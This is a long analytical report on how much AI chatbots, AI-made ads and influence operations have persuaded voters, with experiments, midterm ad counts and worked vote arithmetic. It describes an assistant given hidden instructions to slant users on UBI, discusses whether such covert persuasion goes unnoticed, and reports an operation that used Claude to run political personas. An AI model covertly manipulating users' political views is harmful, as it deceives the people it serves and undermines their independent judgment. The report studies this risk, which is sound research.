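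The assistant had hidden instructions to watch for conversations that touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then mention UBI and add a sentence or two for or against it, at most once per conversation and only where the remark fitted. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have settled views, and because everyday questions about work and money lead to it naturally. Abortion, by contrast, came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

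Even so, after five weeks only a third of the group had had a conversation in which UBI came up. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and put suggested topics about money on the home page. By the end, 60% had had such a conversation. The researchers estimate that reaching 60% would have taken another 11 weeks without these changes.

The 60% figure overstates how many people heard an argument. The assistant often hedged by praising UBI before raising a doubt, especially when it was supposed to argue against the policy. By the time the final survey opened, only 44% had heard it argue its assigned side. It raised UBI in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

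The 0.034 SD effect of the hidden argument, given earlier, amounts to 0.05 points on the final survey's five-point scale, or 1 percentage point on the hypothetical ballot. The 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation amounts to 0.49 points on the same scale, or 21 percentage points on the ballot.

The smaller effect is only just distinguishable from zero. It passes the one-sided test the researchers had chosen in advance, which detects movement only in the intended direction, but its confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069 SD. Even the upper end of that interval is less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. None of the seven weekly surveys showed a detectable effect, and the estimates did not grow over time.

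### Why one open conversation did ten times as much

Many people never heard the argument, but that explains only part of the gap. The estimated effect on the people it reached was only 0.068 SD, so reaching everyone on the same terms would have doubled the overall effect, and the open conversation's effect would still have been about five times as large.

Some of that remaining gap may be due to timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while someone in the other group might have heard a remark about UBI weeks before the final survey. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before that survey. Among them, hearing the argument had an estimated effect of 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. People ended up in this group through their own use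 of the assistant, and the researchers warn against reading the estimate as causal. If it is accurate, recent exposure doubles the effect again.

On these figures, the tenfold gap is the product of a factor of about two for people who never heard the argument, another two for the delay, and two and a half for everything else. Much of that last factor probably comes from the weaker message. The passages that named UBI in the hidden-argument group came in the middle of replies about something else and had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, so a passing remark should persuade much less than a sustained argument.

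Some participants may also have changed their answers because they could see what the researchers wanted, which would have inflated the open conversation's effect. Participants rated it 1.55 SD higher than a neutral chat on whether it was trying to persuade them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing a bot's instructions halved its effect, which suggests that a polite wish to please the researchers is not the main reason for the effect, though it could be part of it.

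Both models behind the assistant could persuade people, so their ability was not the problem. Before the launch, Velez and colleagues had people on a paid survey site discuss UBI with one of the two models. Support for the opposing view rose by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with the other, both well above the 0.36 SD from the open conversation with registered voters. If the conversations were otherwise similar, people who regularly take paid surveys may be easier to persuade than the voters a campaign has to win.

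Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the problem either. In an earlier trial on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. This effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD, no longer detectable, after nine. The researchers did not preregister the trial, but it suggests that a chatbot can persuade people while hiding its purpose, so long as they are already talking about the subject.

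Users with the most openings for UBI moved no further than those with the fewest, but this is weak evidence that the message itself was ineffective. The two groups averaged only 1.87 and 0.78 persuasive conversations. If each conversation added equally to the overall effect, the first group should have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the second. The margin of error on the estimate for the whole sample is already larger than that, so the experiment could not have detected the difference.

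### What users noticed

Despite its restraint, the assistant did not completely hide its purpose. At the end, people who had received the hidden argument were more inclined than users of the ordinary assistant to say that their assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend or keep using it.

These differences are about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale and only just reach statistical significance. This group still sent about as many messages as the others and reported the same trust in the assistant. Eight weeks may be too short for mild doubts to drive people away, particularly when the researchers were paying them to stay. But the consent form warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more alert to it than ordinary users.

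More forceful messages are also more obvious, which would be a problem for a company that wanted to influence its users. Velez and colleagues illustrated this by replaying 437 real opening messages from users and generating replies under the open persuasion instructions. They scored these and the original replies with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The openly persuasive replies scored 0.41 SD lower. The entire drop came from replies that brought up UBI, so the penalty was for the advocacy itself.

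Velez and colleagues conclude that persuasion that is both effective and undetected may be hard to achieve by changing a chatbot's instructions alone. Their experiment supports this for the instructions they tested, but they tested only a mild version and a fully open one. An intermediate version might have moved people several times as far as the mild one and still escaped most users' notice.

### Reasons the true effect could be smaller or larger

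Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election. UBI is an unfamiliar issue, and politicians from both parties have supported similar ideas, whereas most voters in a presidential race already have a side. Nobody was campaigning against the assistant's message, and in Kalla and Broockman's studies early effects faded as election day approached. The payments for ten conversations a week, the digest story, and the suggested topics also gave the assistant more chances to raise UBI than it would normally have.

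A determined company could also do more than the researchers did. They changed only the assistant's instructions, but Hackenburg and colleagues showed that training a model to be more persuasive can add several points to its effect. A classifier found that participants had about 18 conversations each in which the assistant could have raised UBI, but it did so in only 11% of them. Exposure was rare partly because people seldom talked about the economy and partly because the researchers had told the assistant to hold back.

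Four weeks is also a short time to build trust, and people who have confided in the same chatbot for years might take its opinions more seriously. In the experiment, those who trusted the assistant beforehand moved somewhat further than those who did not (0.060 SD versus 0.021 SD), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

It is less clear whether the sample raises or lowers the measured effect. Participants were more Democratic than registered voters in the three states (52% Democrats and 16% Republicans, against 39% and 31%), and more of them had voted in 2024. If Zaller's theory is right, more politically engaged people may be harder to persuade. But participants had also agreed to use a new AI system for three months, so they may be more open to what it tells them.

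The experiment also covered only one issue, and it measured opinions rather than votes, so it can't show whether people who warmed slightly to UBI would have voted differently. Kalla also co-wrote the review of 49 campaign experiments and the study with Chen, so much of the evidence that field effects are small comes from overlapping teams. Allcott's and Coppock's groups reached similar conclusions about advertising, but no independent team has yet repeated the eight-week test.

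Velez and colleagues caution that an effect this small could matter in a close election, and note that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots for more of their lives. A canvasser has to visit every voter, whereas a company could give the same instruction to all its users in an afternoon. How much such an instruction would affect the vote also depends on how long its effect lasts. The researchers had planned to question participants again four weeks after the final survey, but cancelled because the first effect was so small.

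## Observing real elections and influence operations

Velez and colleagues had to build an assistant and pay people to use it before they could measure anything. Real elections produce records without a researcher's help, such as what campaigns spent, how often a platform showed an ad, how many voters answered a text, and what people told pollsters. These records cover real campaigns with real opponents, which experiments rarely do. But voters weren't randomly assigned to see the messages, so we can learn much more from the records about exposure than about persuasion.

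### The reviews of 2024

In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay concluded that the available evidence did not support the fear, shared by many commentators, that AI would flood the 2024 elections with convincing lies. They argued that false content was already cheap to produce before AI, and that its spread depends more on how many people want it than on how much of it exists.

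Counts of false content from that year fit their view. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, looked for viral AI fakes around the British, French and European Parliament elections and found 27. VICE reported that the institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European results.

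These counts cover only the fakes that somebody recognised. A fact-checker can spot a video of a politician saying something outrageous, but not an ordinary campaign email that a language model wrote. Nor did anyone measure how many votes the 27 viral items moved, so Simon and Altay's conclusion rests partly on earlier research on how hard voters are to persuade. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that one more message makes little difference in a big election because voters already see so many, though AI content might matter more where little other information circulates. That exception fits Lin and colleagues' experiments, in which the largest effects were on an obscure ballot question about psychedelic drugs.

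Precautions may also have helped prevent trouble from AI in the 2024 elections. According to PolitiFact, sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections, and many required labels on synthetic media close to polling day. If the laws deterred people from making deepfakes, the lack of trouble is weaker evidence of what AI could do in an election without them.

Chatbots do not seem to have become much more persuasive since then, going by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's rough comparison. But how much campaigns used AI had changed by 2026.

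### Counting AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The main source for AI advertising in the midterms is the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads. It found 33 AI ads in its first count in May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. By mid-October the count was 220 ads and $137 million, and by the end of the month spending had reached the $187 million that Deck reported.

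The Wesleyan Media Project looked for news stories about AI ads, for ads that carried an AI disclaimer, and for AI visuals in the ads it was already tracking. All three methods are more likely to find conspicuous cases. The federal government and many states don't require a label, as the project's co-director Michael Franz explained in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. His team can catch a deepfake of Barack Obama patting a candidate for governor of Maine on the back, but it misses subtler uses. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos in one count carried no disclosure.

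The total is too low, and the split between the parties may also be wrong. Republican-affiliated groups made about 90% of the ads and accounted for 88% of the money in the October count, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). If Republicans preferred lurid deepfakes while Democrats used AI for scripts and backgrounds, the count would exaggerate the gap. Counting errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this wide, but nobody knows its true size.

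The growth since 2024 is harder to interpret. If $187 million is 3,000 times the 2024 figure, campaigns spent only about $62,000 on AI ads in that entire cycle. That is tiny for a presidential election, and the figure may be low partly because few people were tracking AI ads.

Even $187 million was a small part of the advertising that voters saw. In the two weeks to 11 October alone, the two sides spent $463 million on Senate races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

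Spending figures don't show who saw the ads. Platforms publish impressions, the number of times an ad appeared on a screen, which are a closer but still imperfect measure of exposure. PolitiFact reported that Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, posted six AI-generated ads mocking James Talarico over several days. Suppose Facebook had shown them 1.4 million times and the average viewer accounted for four of those impressions. The ads would have reached 350,000 people, but some would live outside Texas, many would scroll past, and a good number would already have disliked Talarico.

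The ads may not have been meant for undecided voters. Drawing on Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that AI videos are made to spread among online influencers who already like the candidate. That can bring in donations and followers without winning local votes. Similarly, Allcott and colleagues found that nearly half of the presidential ad impressions on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 were for fundraising ads.

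### Texts from chatbots and questions to them

A few campaigns used AI to hold conversations with voters, the format that does best in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns loading a language model with approved material and instructions. The model then texts voters, records what they care about and sometimes tries to change their minds. One system can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, used the technology, though he told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI".

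*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign's report that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, that is 1,700 replies, of which 170 to 340 became long exchanges. The figures come from a single campaign, and some replies may have been requests to stop. But they can support a firm conclusion, because the number of replies limits how many voters the conversations could have persuaded. If 1,700 people replied and the candidate lost by 5,000 votes, the conversations did not decide the race, however persuasive they were.

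Voters can also go to a chatbot themselves. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults between 12 and 18 October, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). About half of adults use chatbots, so roughly one user in six was asking about the elections. Most of those asking wanted information about candidates or issues.

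An earlier poll had suggested wider use. In May, 15% of 1,892 registered voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the gap does not prove that people changed their plans. Still, people often do less than they intend, and a study that treated the 15% as actual users could have counted nearly twice as many as there were. Caucus AI also notes that many more voters will see AI answers at the top of Google's search results. Voters who read those summaries may not think of it as using a chatbot.

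Chatbot logs give seemingly inconsistent figures for how often people discuss politics. Velez and colleagues cited a figure of about 0.51% for the share of American Claude conversations that concerned elections or voting in late September. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that between 5 and 18% of queries were political in two other collections, one from Grok and one of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. The figures may differ because "political" covers far more than elections, Grok is part of a social network full of political argument, and people who donate their chats may not be typical.

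The Claude figure is also compatible with Pew's, because Claude's counts conversations and Pew's counts people. If one user in six asks about the election, and those users do so in 3% of their conversations, the election accounts for 0.5% of all conversations. Estimating how many voters a chatbot could have influenced requires the share of people, and 8% of American adults is more than 20 million.

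Nagler found that these users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgements about whom to support. A wrong answer about a deadline could still keep someone from voting without changing their opinion, and no study of persuasion would detect that. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. For most kinds of answers, about 92 to 95% were accurate, though accuracy was lower in Spanish.

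### Did the AI ads fail?

After the midterms, several commentators concluded that the AI ads had not worked. Tadepalli makes this case most carefully. Republicans did about 90% of the AI ad spending and lost badly. If the ads had changed minds, he argues, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls would partly have missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that campaigns admitted the ads were not very effective.

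The first half of this argument would also imply that conventional television ads failed, and that the more a side spends, the worse it does. Republicans also outspent Democrats on advertising of all kinds, by $267 million to $196 million in Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October. In Texas, only 27% of the $96 million spent in that fortnight favoured Talarico, who won. More likely, outside groups spent heavily in Texas because they feared losing it. The president's party has also lost House seats in nearly every midterm since the Civil War, a pattern that began long before deepfakes existed.

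Comparing the result with the polls does not show what would have happened without AI ads, because the polls would already include any voters the ads had persuaded. Wesleyan had found 164 of the ads by early September. A voter who saw one in August and moved to the Republicans would have told pollsters so in October. Beating the polls could therefore be evidence only of persuasion in the last few days, or of changes in turnout that pollsters did not expect.

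Polls miss for many other reasons. Five days before the vote, Dimock (2026) warned in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* about fake respondents, surveys that use AI to simulate answers, and the unknowns of this election. In 2020 the polls were wrong by about four points in the other direction, and a task force of American pollsters could not establish why.

A rough calculation shows that the four-point miss is weak evidence about whether the AI ads worked. Suppose that the ads either gave Republicans one extra point, which came too late for the polls to detect, or did nothing, and that both seemed equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that other causes make polls miss by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Learning that the polls underestimated Democrats by 4 points would then lower the probability that the ads worked from 50% to 43%. If the polls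 had underestimated Republicans by 4 points instead, the probability would have risen to 55%, and news reports would probably have credited AI with swinging the midterms.

Admissions by campaign staff are slightly better evidence, since people rarely volunteer that they wasted money. But strategists who have just lost may prefer to blame a new tool rather than the candidate or the president. The Republican strategists in Javaid's report said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads, but anyone hoping to make more of those ads would also have reason to say so.

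Tadepalli may well be right that the effect was small. The field experiments on canvassing and advertising suggest this, as does the low response to the texts. The election result adds almost nothing to that evidence. To learn more from the midterms, researchers would need to know where each AI ad ran, so that they could look for a natural experiment like the staggered spread of Fox News. A campaign could get better evidence by choosing at random which postcodes get the AI ad, an ordinary ad or neither. That would also show whether the AI ad worked better than the ordinary one.

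### Covert operations and the Breakout Scale

Governments and hired firms also run influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them. The operators do not publish their budgets, and nobody votes on the outcome, so investigators judge an operation mainly by how far its content spreads. They usually measure this with the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published in 2020.

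| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading beyond one community |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or to a call for violence |

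In 2024, OpenAI, which Nimmo had joined, used the scale in its first report on covert operations. The report described five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel, and none scored above 2. Tadepalli notes that many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

This is good evidence that those five operations did not reach a large audience. It is weaker evidence about influence operations in general, because OpenAI can report only the ones it catches, and crude operations are easier to catch. An operation that runs an openly available model on its own computers would never appear in OpenAI's reports. Tadepalli asks whether anyone has seen a bot account that changed their mind, but people notice the clumsy bots and can't count the ones they took for real people. He also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that posted against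 American export controls on chips. It is hard to say what success would look like for them, because they might have needed to persuade only a few congressional staff that the public was on their side.

A message's spread may also differ from its persuasive effect. A fake that a celebrity repeats to mock it would reach category 5 but might persuade nobody. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to manage more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X and decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. The operators seemed to want long-running relationships more than large audiences, and a scale of spread would rank their work low whether or not it succeeded. The same is true of private chatbot conversations, which are persuasive in experiments but don't spread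 at all.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

The best study of whether a real influence operation changed opinions predates modern chatbots. During the 2016 American campaign, the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company, ran thousands of social media accounts that posed as Americans, many of them supporting Donald Trump. Facebook later estimated that as many as 126 million people might have received the agency's Facebook posts. That figure counted everyone who could have scrolled past even one post in two years, but headlines treated it as a measure of influence.

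Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied exposure to the agency's campaign on Twitter. They used a panel of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names and whom the polling company YouGov interviewed repeatedly in 2016. Twitter had published a list of accounts that it attributed to Russia. The team collected posts from the accounts each person followed and worked out how many posts from the listed accounts, original or retweeted, could have appeared in that person's feed. They then tested whether people with more of these posts in their feeds had changed their opinions or votes more than others between interviews.

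One per cent of users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats and independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

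The study measured only potential exposure, since people may not have looked at the posts in their feeds. People also chose whom to follow, so those with heavy and light exposure to Russian content differed from the start. This selection bias probably strengthens the finding, though. Strong Republicans were likely to firm up behind Trump as the election approached, whatever they read. That should have made the Russian posts look more effective than they were, but the team still found no relationship.

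Eady and colleagues studied only Twitter, not Facebook or the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats and newspapers covered for weeks. They warn against concluding that the rest of the Russian campaign had no effect. In 2016 the Russian posts also reached people who had been hearing about both candidates for months.

For AI, the design would need a list of AI-run accounts and a panel of people willing to share what they saw. Company threat reports could supply part of the list. The panel has become harder to build because Twitter, now X, ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023, and chatbot conversations don't appear in a public feed.

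### When finding no effect is informative

A study can find no effect because there was none, or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. That result is evidence of no effect only if the study would probably have detected a real one. Researchers can work this out in advance from the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance if they repeated the study.

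By the usual convention, an estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short of that threshold half the time. For a study to detect an effect 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest effect a study can reliably detect is therefore about 2.8 standard errors.

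With 1,000 voters in each group, the study of the swimming-pool leaflet described at the start has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so it can reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. If it finds no effect, the leaflet may still have moved support by 3 points. The study is therefore quite informative about whether the leaflet changed the result if the pool wins by 20 points, but nearly useless if the pool wins by only 2.

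The same arithmetic applies to the midterm polls. If polling errors from other causes have a standard deviation of 4 points, the polling miss can reliably reveal an AI effect only if that effect is at least about 11 points and all of it came after the polls. Looking at many races at once helps less than it seems to, because polls tend to miss in the same direction everywhere. Nobody expected the ads to have an effect that large, so it isn't surprising that the result showed no sign of them.

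Eady and colleagues' study is also more sensitive than it first looks. A tenth of their panel received nearly all the Russian posts, so it is roughly a comparison of 150 people with 1,350. On simple assumptions, the smallest difference in vote choice it could detect is about 12 points. Asking the same people earlier how they meant to vote lowers that figure considerably, because most voters don't change their minds. If the earlier answer had a correlation of 0.9 with the final vote, the smallest detectable difference would be about 5 points.

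A 5-point effect would have applied only to the heavily exposed tenth of Twitter users, and about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If 5% of that group had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the gap between the candidates would have changed by about 0.2 points across the electorate. To win, Clinton needed all three of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost Wisconsin by 0.77 points. So an effect of this size, which the study could have missed, would probably have been too small to change the result unless the exposed users were concentrated in those states. The study is informative mainly because it measured exposure, since a survey of the same size without that data could not have ruled out a far larger effect.

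A study of chatbots in the 2026 election would have needed many more people. If 8% of a panel had asked a chatbot about the election, the share Pew found, and researchers had equally good information about earlier voting intentions, they would have needed about 50,000 people to detect a 1-point difference in how the askers voted. Pew's survey, large by the standards of polling, had 5,273.

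## Calculating how many votes AI could have moved

Without a panel of 50,000 voters, an analyst can still estimate how many votes an AI campaign moved by multiplying a chain of simpler numbers:

votes moved = voters × share reached × persuasion effect × real-world discount × share lasting to polling day − votes the other side moved

The persuasion effect here is the change in vote choice that a survey experiment measures right after the message. The real-world discount is the fraction of that effect that remains under ordinary conditions, when nobody is paying people to concentrate. A discount of 14% therefore means that only 14% of the effect remains.

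The effect on the margin also depends on how people's votes change. A voter who switches from the leader to the runner-up changes the margin by two, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. A supporter who votes instead of staying home changes it by one, as does an opponent who stays home or votes for a minor candidate.

The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots mainly convert opponents or mobilise supporters. Vargiu and Nai note that the bots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments were better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at mobilising supporters, so most of the votes they moved would count twice in the margin. In the petition experiments, most of the people whom bots persuaded to sign were already on the bot's side, which is closer to mobilisation.

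### A race with a million voters

Suppose a million people vote and candidate A beats candidate B by 505,000 to 495,000, a margin of 10,000. To reverse the result, B needs a net 5,001 voters to switch from A, or 10,001 more supporters to turn out.

If a conversation with B's chatbot still has a 5-point effect on polling day, and all of that effect comes from voters switching to B, then B needs conversations with about 100,000 people, or one voter in ten. If the effect on polling day is 0.5 points, B needs conversations with about a million people, which is the whole electorate.

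Suppose that 40% of the effect lasts until the vote, roughly what the British experiments found after a month, and that the discount is 14%, the median guess in a survey of experts by Chen and colleagues. A five-point effect on polling day would then require an effect of 89 points right after the conversation, which is absurd. A 0.5-point effect would require about 9 points, well within the range that chatbots achieve in survey experiments on policy issues. Chatbots have smaller effects on support for candidates. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the pro-Harris bot raised her share of intended votes by only 2.1 points.

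### Where the figure of 57,000 votes comes from

The cost figures quoted earlier, $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot against $100 for video ads, come from the most detailed calculation of this kind, by Chen and colleagues. (The version published in a journal in 2026 gives $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*)

They started with what remained of the chatbot's and the video's effects after five weeks, about 5 points, so their figures already account for fading.

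They then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest because campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. That reduces the 5-point effect to 0.05 points, or one viewer in 2,000. Practitioners told them that 1,000 impressions had cost about $50 in the 2024 campaign, so each vote would cost about $100. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which would yield 21,000 votes.

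For chatbots, the researchers recruited people in three ways.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote at a 5-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, unpaid | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, so conversations with all of them, at 5 points each, would yield at most 5,500 votes. Meta has far more users, but few of them want to talk. The paid ad led to 73 conversations from 8,253 viewers. At that rate, showing it to 130 million people, about half of American adults, would lead to 1.1 million conversations, or 57,000 votes at 5 points each.

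Chen and colleagues cut the video's effect to 1% of its survey value but left the chatbot's at 100%, which they list among the limitations of the exercise. This choice is defensible if the aim is to avoid understating the danger from chatbots, but it largely determines which method looks cheaper. The next table applies the same discount to both effects.

| Share of survey effect remaining | Chatbot votes | Chatbot cost per vote | Video votes | Video cost per vote |
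|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57,000 | $48–74 | 2.1 million | $1 |
| 14% | 8,000 | $340–530 | 294,000 | $7 |
| 1% | 570 | $4,800–7,400 | 21,000 | $100 |

The published comparison uses the chatbot's figure from the top row and the video's from the bottom row. Within any single row, the video is about 50 to 75 times cheaper. If the video kept 14% of its effect, as the median expert guessed, it would still be cheaper than a chatbot that kept all of its effect.

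These rows test how sensitive the estimate is to one assumption and are not forecasts. Using the same discount for both methods probably understates the effect of chatbots. Impressions include people who looked away, and much of the experts' discount must reflect that. Someone who has typed two replies to a chatbot is already paying attention, so applying the full discount to the 73 conversations counts part of it twice.

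There are still good reasons to discount the chatbot results somewhat. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that participants recruited through Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than those recruited through Meta. Hedrih adds that participants knew they were talking to an AI in a scientific study, which may have made it seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would.

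### Other assumptions behind the estimate

The "votes" in this calculation are people who came to support in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Supporting one policy is very different from choosing a candidate. About a third of eligible Americans also do not vote even in a presidential election, so counting only those who turn out would cut 57,000 to about 38,000.

The estimate of $53 per vote for the paid Meta ad is also too low. It is based on all 102 people who said at least one thing to the chatbot, while the 57,000 figure is based on only the 73 who said at least two. Using the 73 for both raises the cost to about $73 per vote.

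Scaling up from 8,253 people to 130 million assumes that the response rate would hold. Chen and colleagues suspect it would fall, because the ads came from a university, which people respond to more readily than other sponsors. Even if the rate held, the votes would be spread across the country. On the most generous assumptions, showing the ad to half the adults in Wisconsin, about 2.3 million people, would produce about 1,000 votes. Hillary Clinton lost the state by about 22,700 votes in 2016.

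The 2025 estimate assumes that chatbots and campaign videos are equally persuasive, which now seems to understate the effect of newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that four models released in 2025 raised support for the same immigration policy by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. If that larger effect faded at the same rate, the undiscounted estimate would rise from 57,000 to about 90,000 votes.

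That increase is real but small compared with the hundredfold range in the table. Differences between models are also modest. In the second experiment, the most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, moved opinion 1.6 times as far as the least persuasive, Grok 4. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely even ten times more persuasive than average ones. Most of an analyst's effort should therefore go to estimating how many voters the message reached.

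### A discount from measurement

Experts' guesses at the discount range from 1% to 60%, but the experiment by Velez and colleagues provides measured effects for calculating it. The covert campaign's effect was 9% as large as the open conversation's on their attitude scale and 5% as large on the hypothetical ballot.

The 9% already reflects the many people who never heard the argument, so multiplying it by the share reached would discount for them twice. Among people the argument did reach, the ratio is about 19%, ranging from zero to about 38%. That figure also reflects the delay before the survey and how brief the hidden remarks were, so it fits a company quietly slanting a general assistant better than a campaign whose chatbot argues openly with volunteers.

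Published persuasion rates can lead to a similar mistake because, as with Fox News, each depends on the audience assumed. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric and donations, gives a persuasion rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric could have reached everyone in the average county, and about 9.45% if it reached one person in ten. Multiplying the higher rate by the whole population would overstate the effect about tenfold.

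A tiny effect can still matter if enough people are exposed to it. In the invented race, suppose that half of the million voters use the same assistant, and its maker secretly instructs it to favour B. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument moved the hypothetical ballot by 1 point across everyone assigned to it. If the same share of the 500,000 users switched, B would gain 5,000 switchers, one fewer than B needs.

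That estimate is too high because the assistant in the experiment argued against whatever view each person held, while a company backing B could gain votes only from users who did not already support B. If half of users already support B, the gain falls to 2,500. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where voters have firmer views. But the interval around the ballot estimate is wide enough to include a gain several times as large, or a loss.

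### Working backwards from the margin

An analyst who distrusts estimates of the persuasion effect can instead use the margin and the number of people reached to calculate how large the effect would have to be. If B's chatbot held 20,000 conversations in the invented race, a quarter of those people would have had to switch sides. No experiment on a well-known candidate has found an effect near that size, so the analyst can reject the claim without estimating how persuasive the bot was. If it held 400,000 conversations, the required effect is 1.25 points, and the claim remains plausible.

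Allcott and Gentzkow made this calculation for false news stories in the 2016 American election. From a survey, they estimated that the average American saw and remembered 0.92 false stories favouring Trump and 0.23 favouring Clinton. Just over half of the people who recalled such stories believed them. For the stories to have changed the result, a single story would have needed the same persuasive effect as 36 television campaign ads. According to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, this means a story would have had to convince about 0.7% of the Clinton voters and non-voters who saw it to vote for Trump.

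The 0.7% sounds small, but it looks implausible when compared with 36 ads. The conclusion therefore depends on earlier research on television ads, whose effects are hard to measure. Relying on voters' memory is another weakness, because a story can leave a voter with a worse opinion of a candidate even after the voter has forgotten it. Gentzkow accepted this objection.

Under the same election system, the calculation clearly gave the opposite result in Florida in 2000. Palm Beach County's "butterfly" ballot listed candidates on two facing pages with a single column of punch holes between them. *The Butterfly Did It*, by Wand, Shotts and colleagues, estimated that the ballot led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to choose Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party by mistake. Each vote that went from Gore to Buchanan changed the margin between Gore and Bush by only one, but 2,000 is nearly four times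 Bush's certified lead of 537 votes.

That claim is far stronger than any yet made about AI and an election. The margin was tiny, everyone who voted in person in the county used the ballot, and the researchers had real votes to compare. Absentee voters in Palm Beach used a different ballot, and Buchanan did much worse among them. Wand and colleagues also had several methods and kinds of data, which let them rule out other explanations for Buchanan's votes.

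### The chance that the result would have differed

Every number in the calculation is uncertain, so its result should be a probability. In the invented race, suppose that B's chatbot held 100,000 conversations and A's held 80,000, and that each conversation raised the chance of a vote for the chatbot's candidate by 5 percentage points on polling day. B gains 5,000 switchers and loses 4,000, a net gain of 1,000 that shifts the margin by 2,000 votes.

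Although the two campaigns' gains mostly cancel, the errors in measuring them combine. If each 5-point figure comes from a separate experiment with about 3,500 people per group, its standard error is about 1.2 points. Across all these conversations, the standard error of the shift in the margin is then about 3,000 votes, which is larger than the shift itself.

Reversing the result required a shift of more than 10,000 votes, which is 8,000 votes, or 2.7 standard errors, above the estimate. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the chance of a shift that large is about 0.4%. The same figures give a 25% chance that B lost votes overall from the exchange of chatbots.

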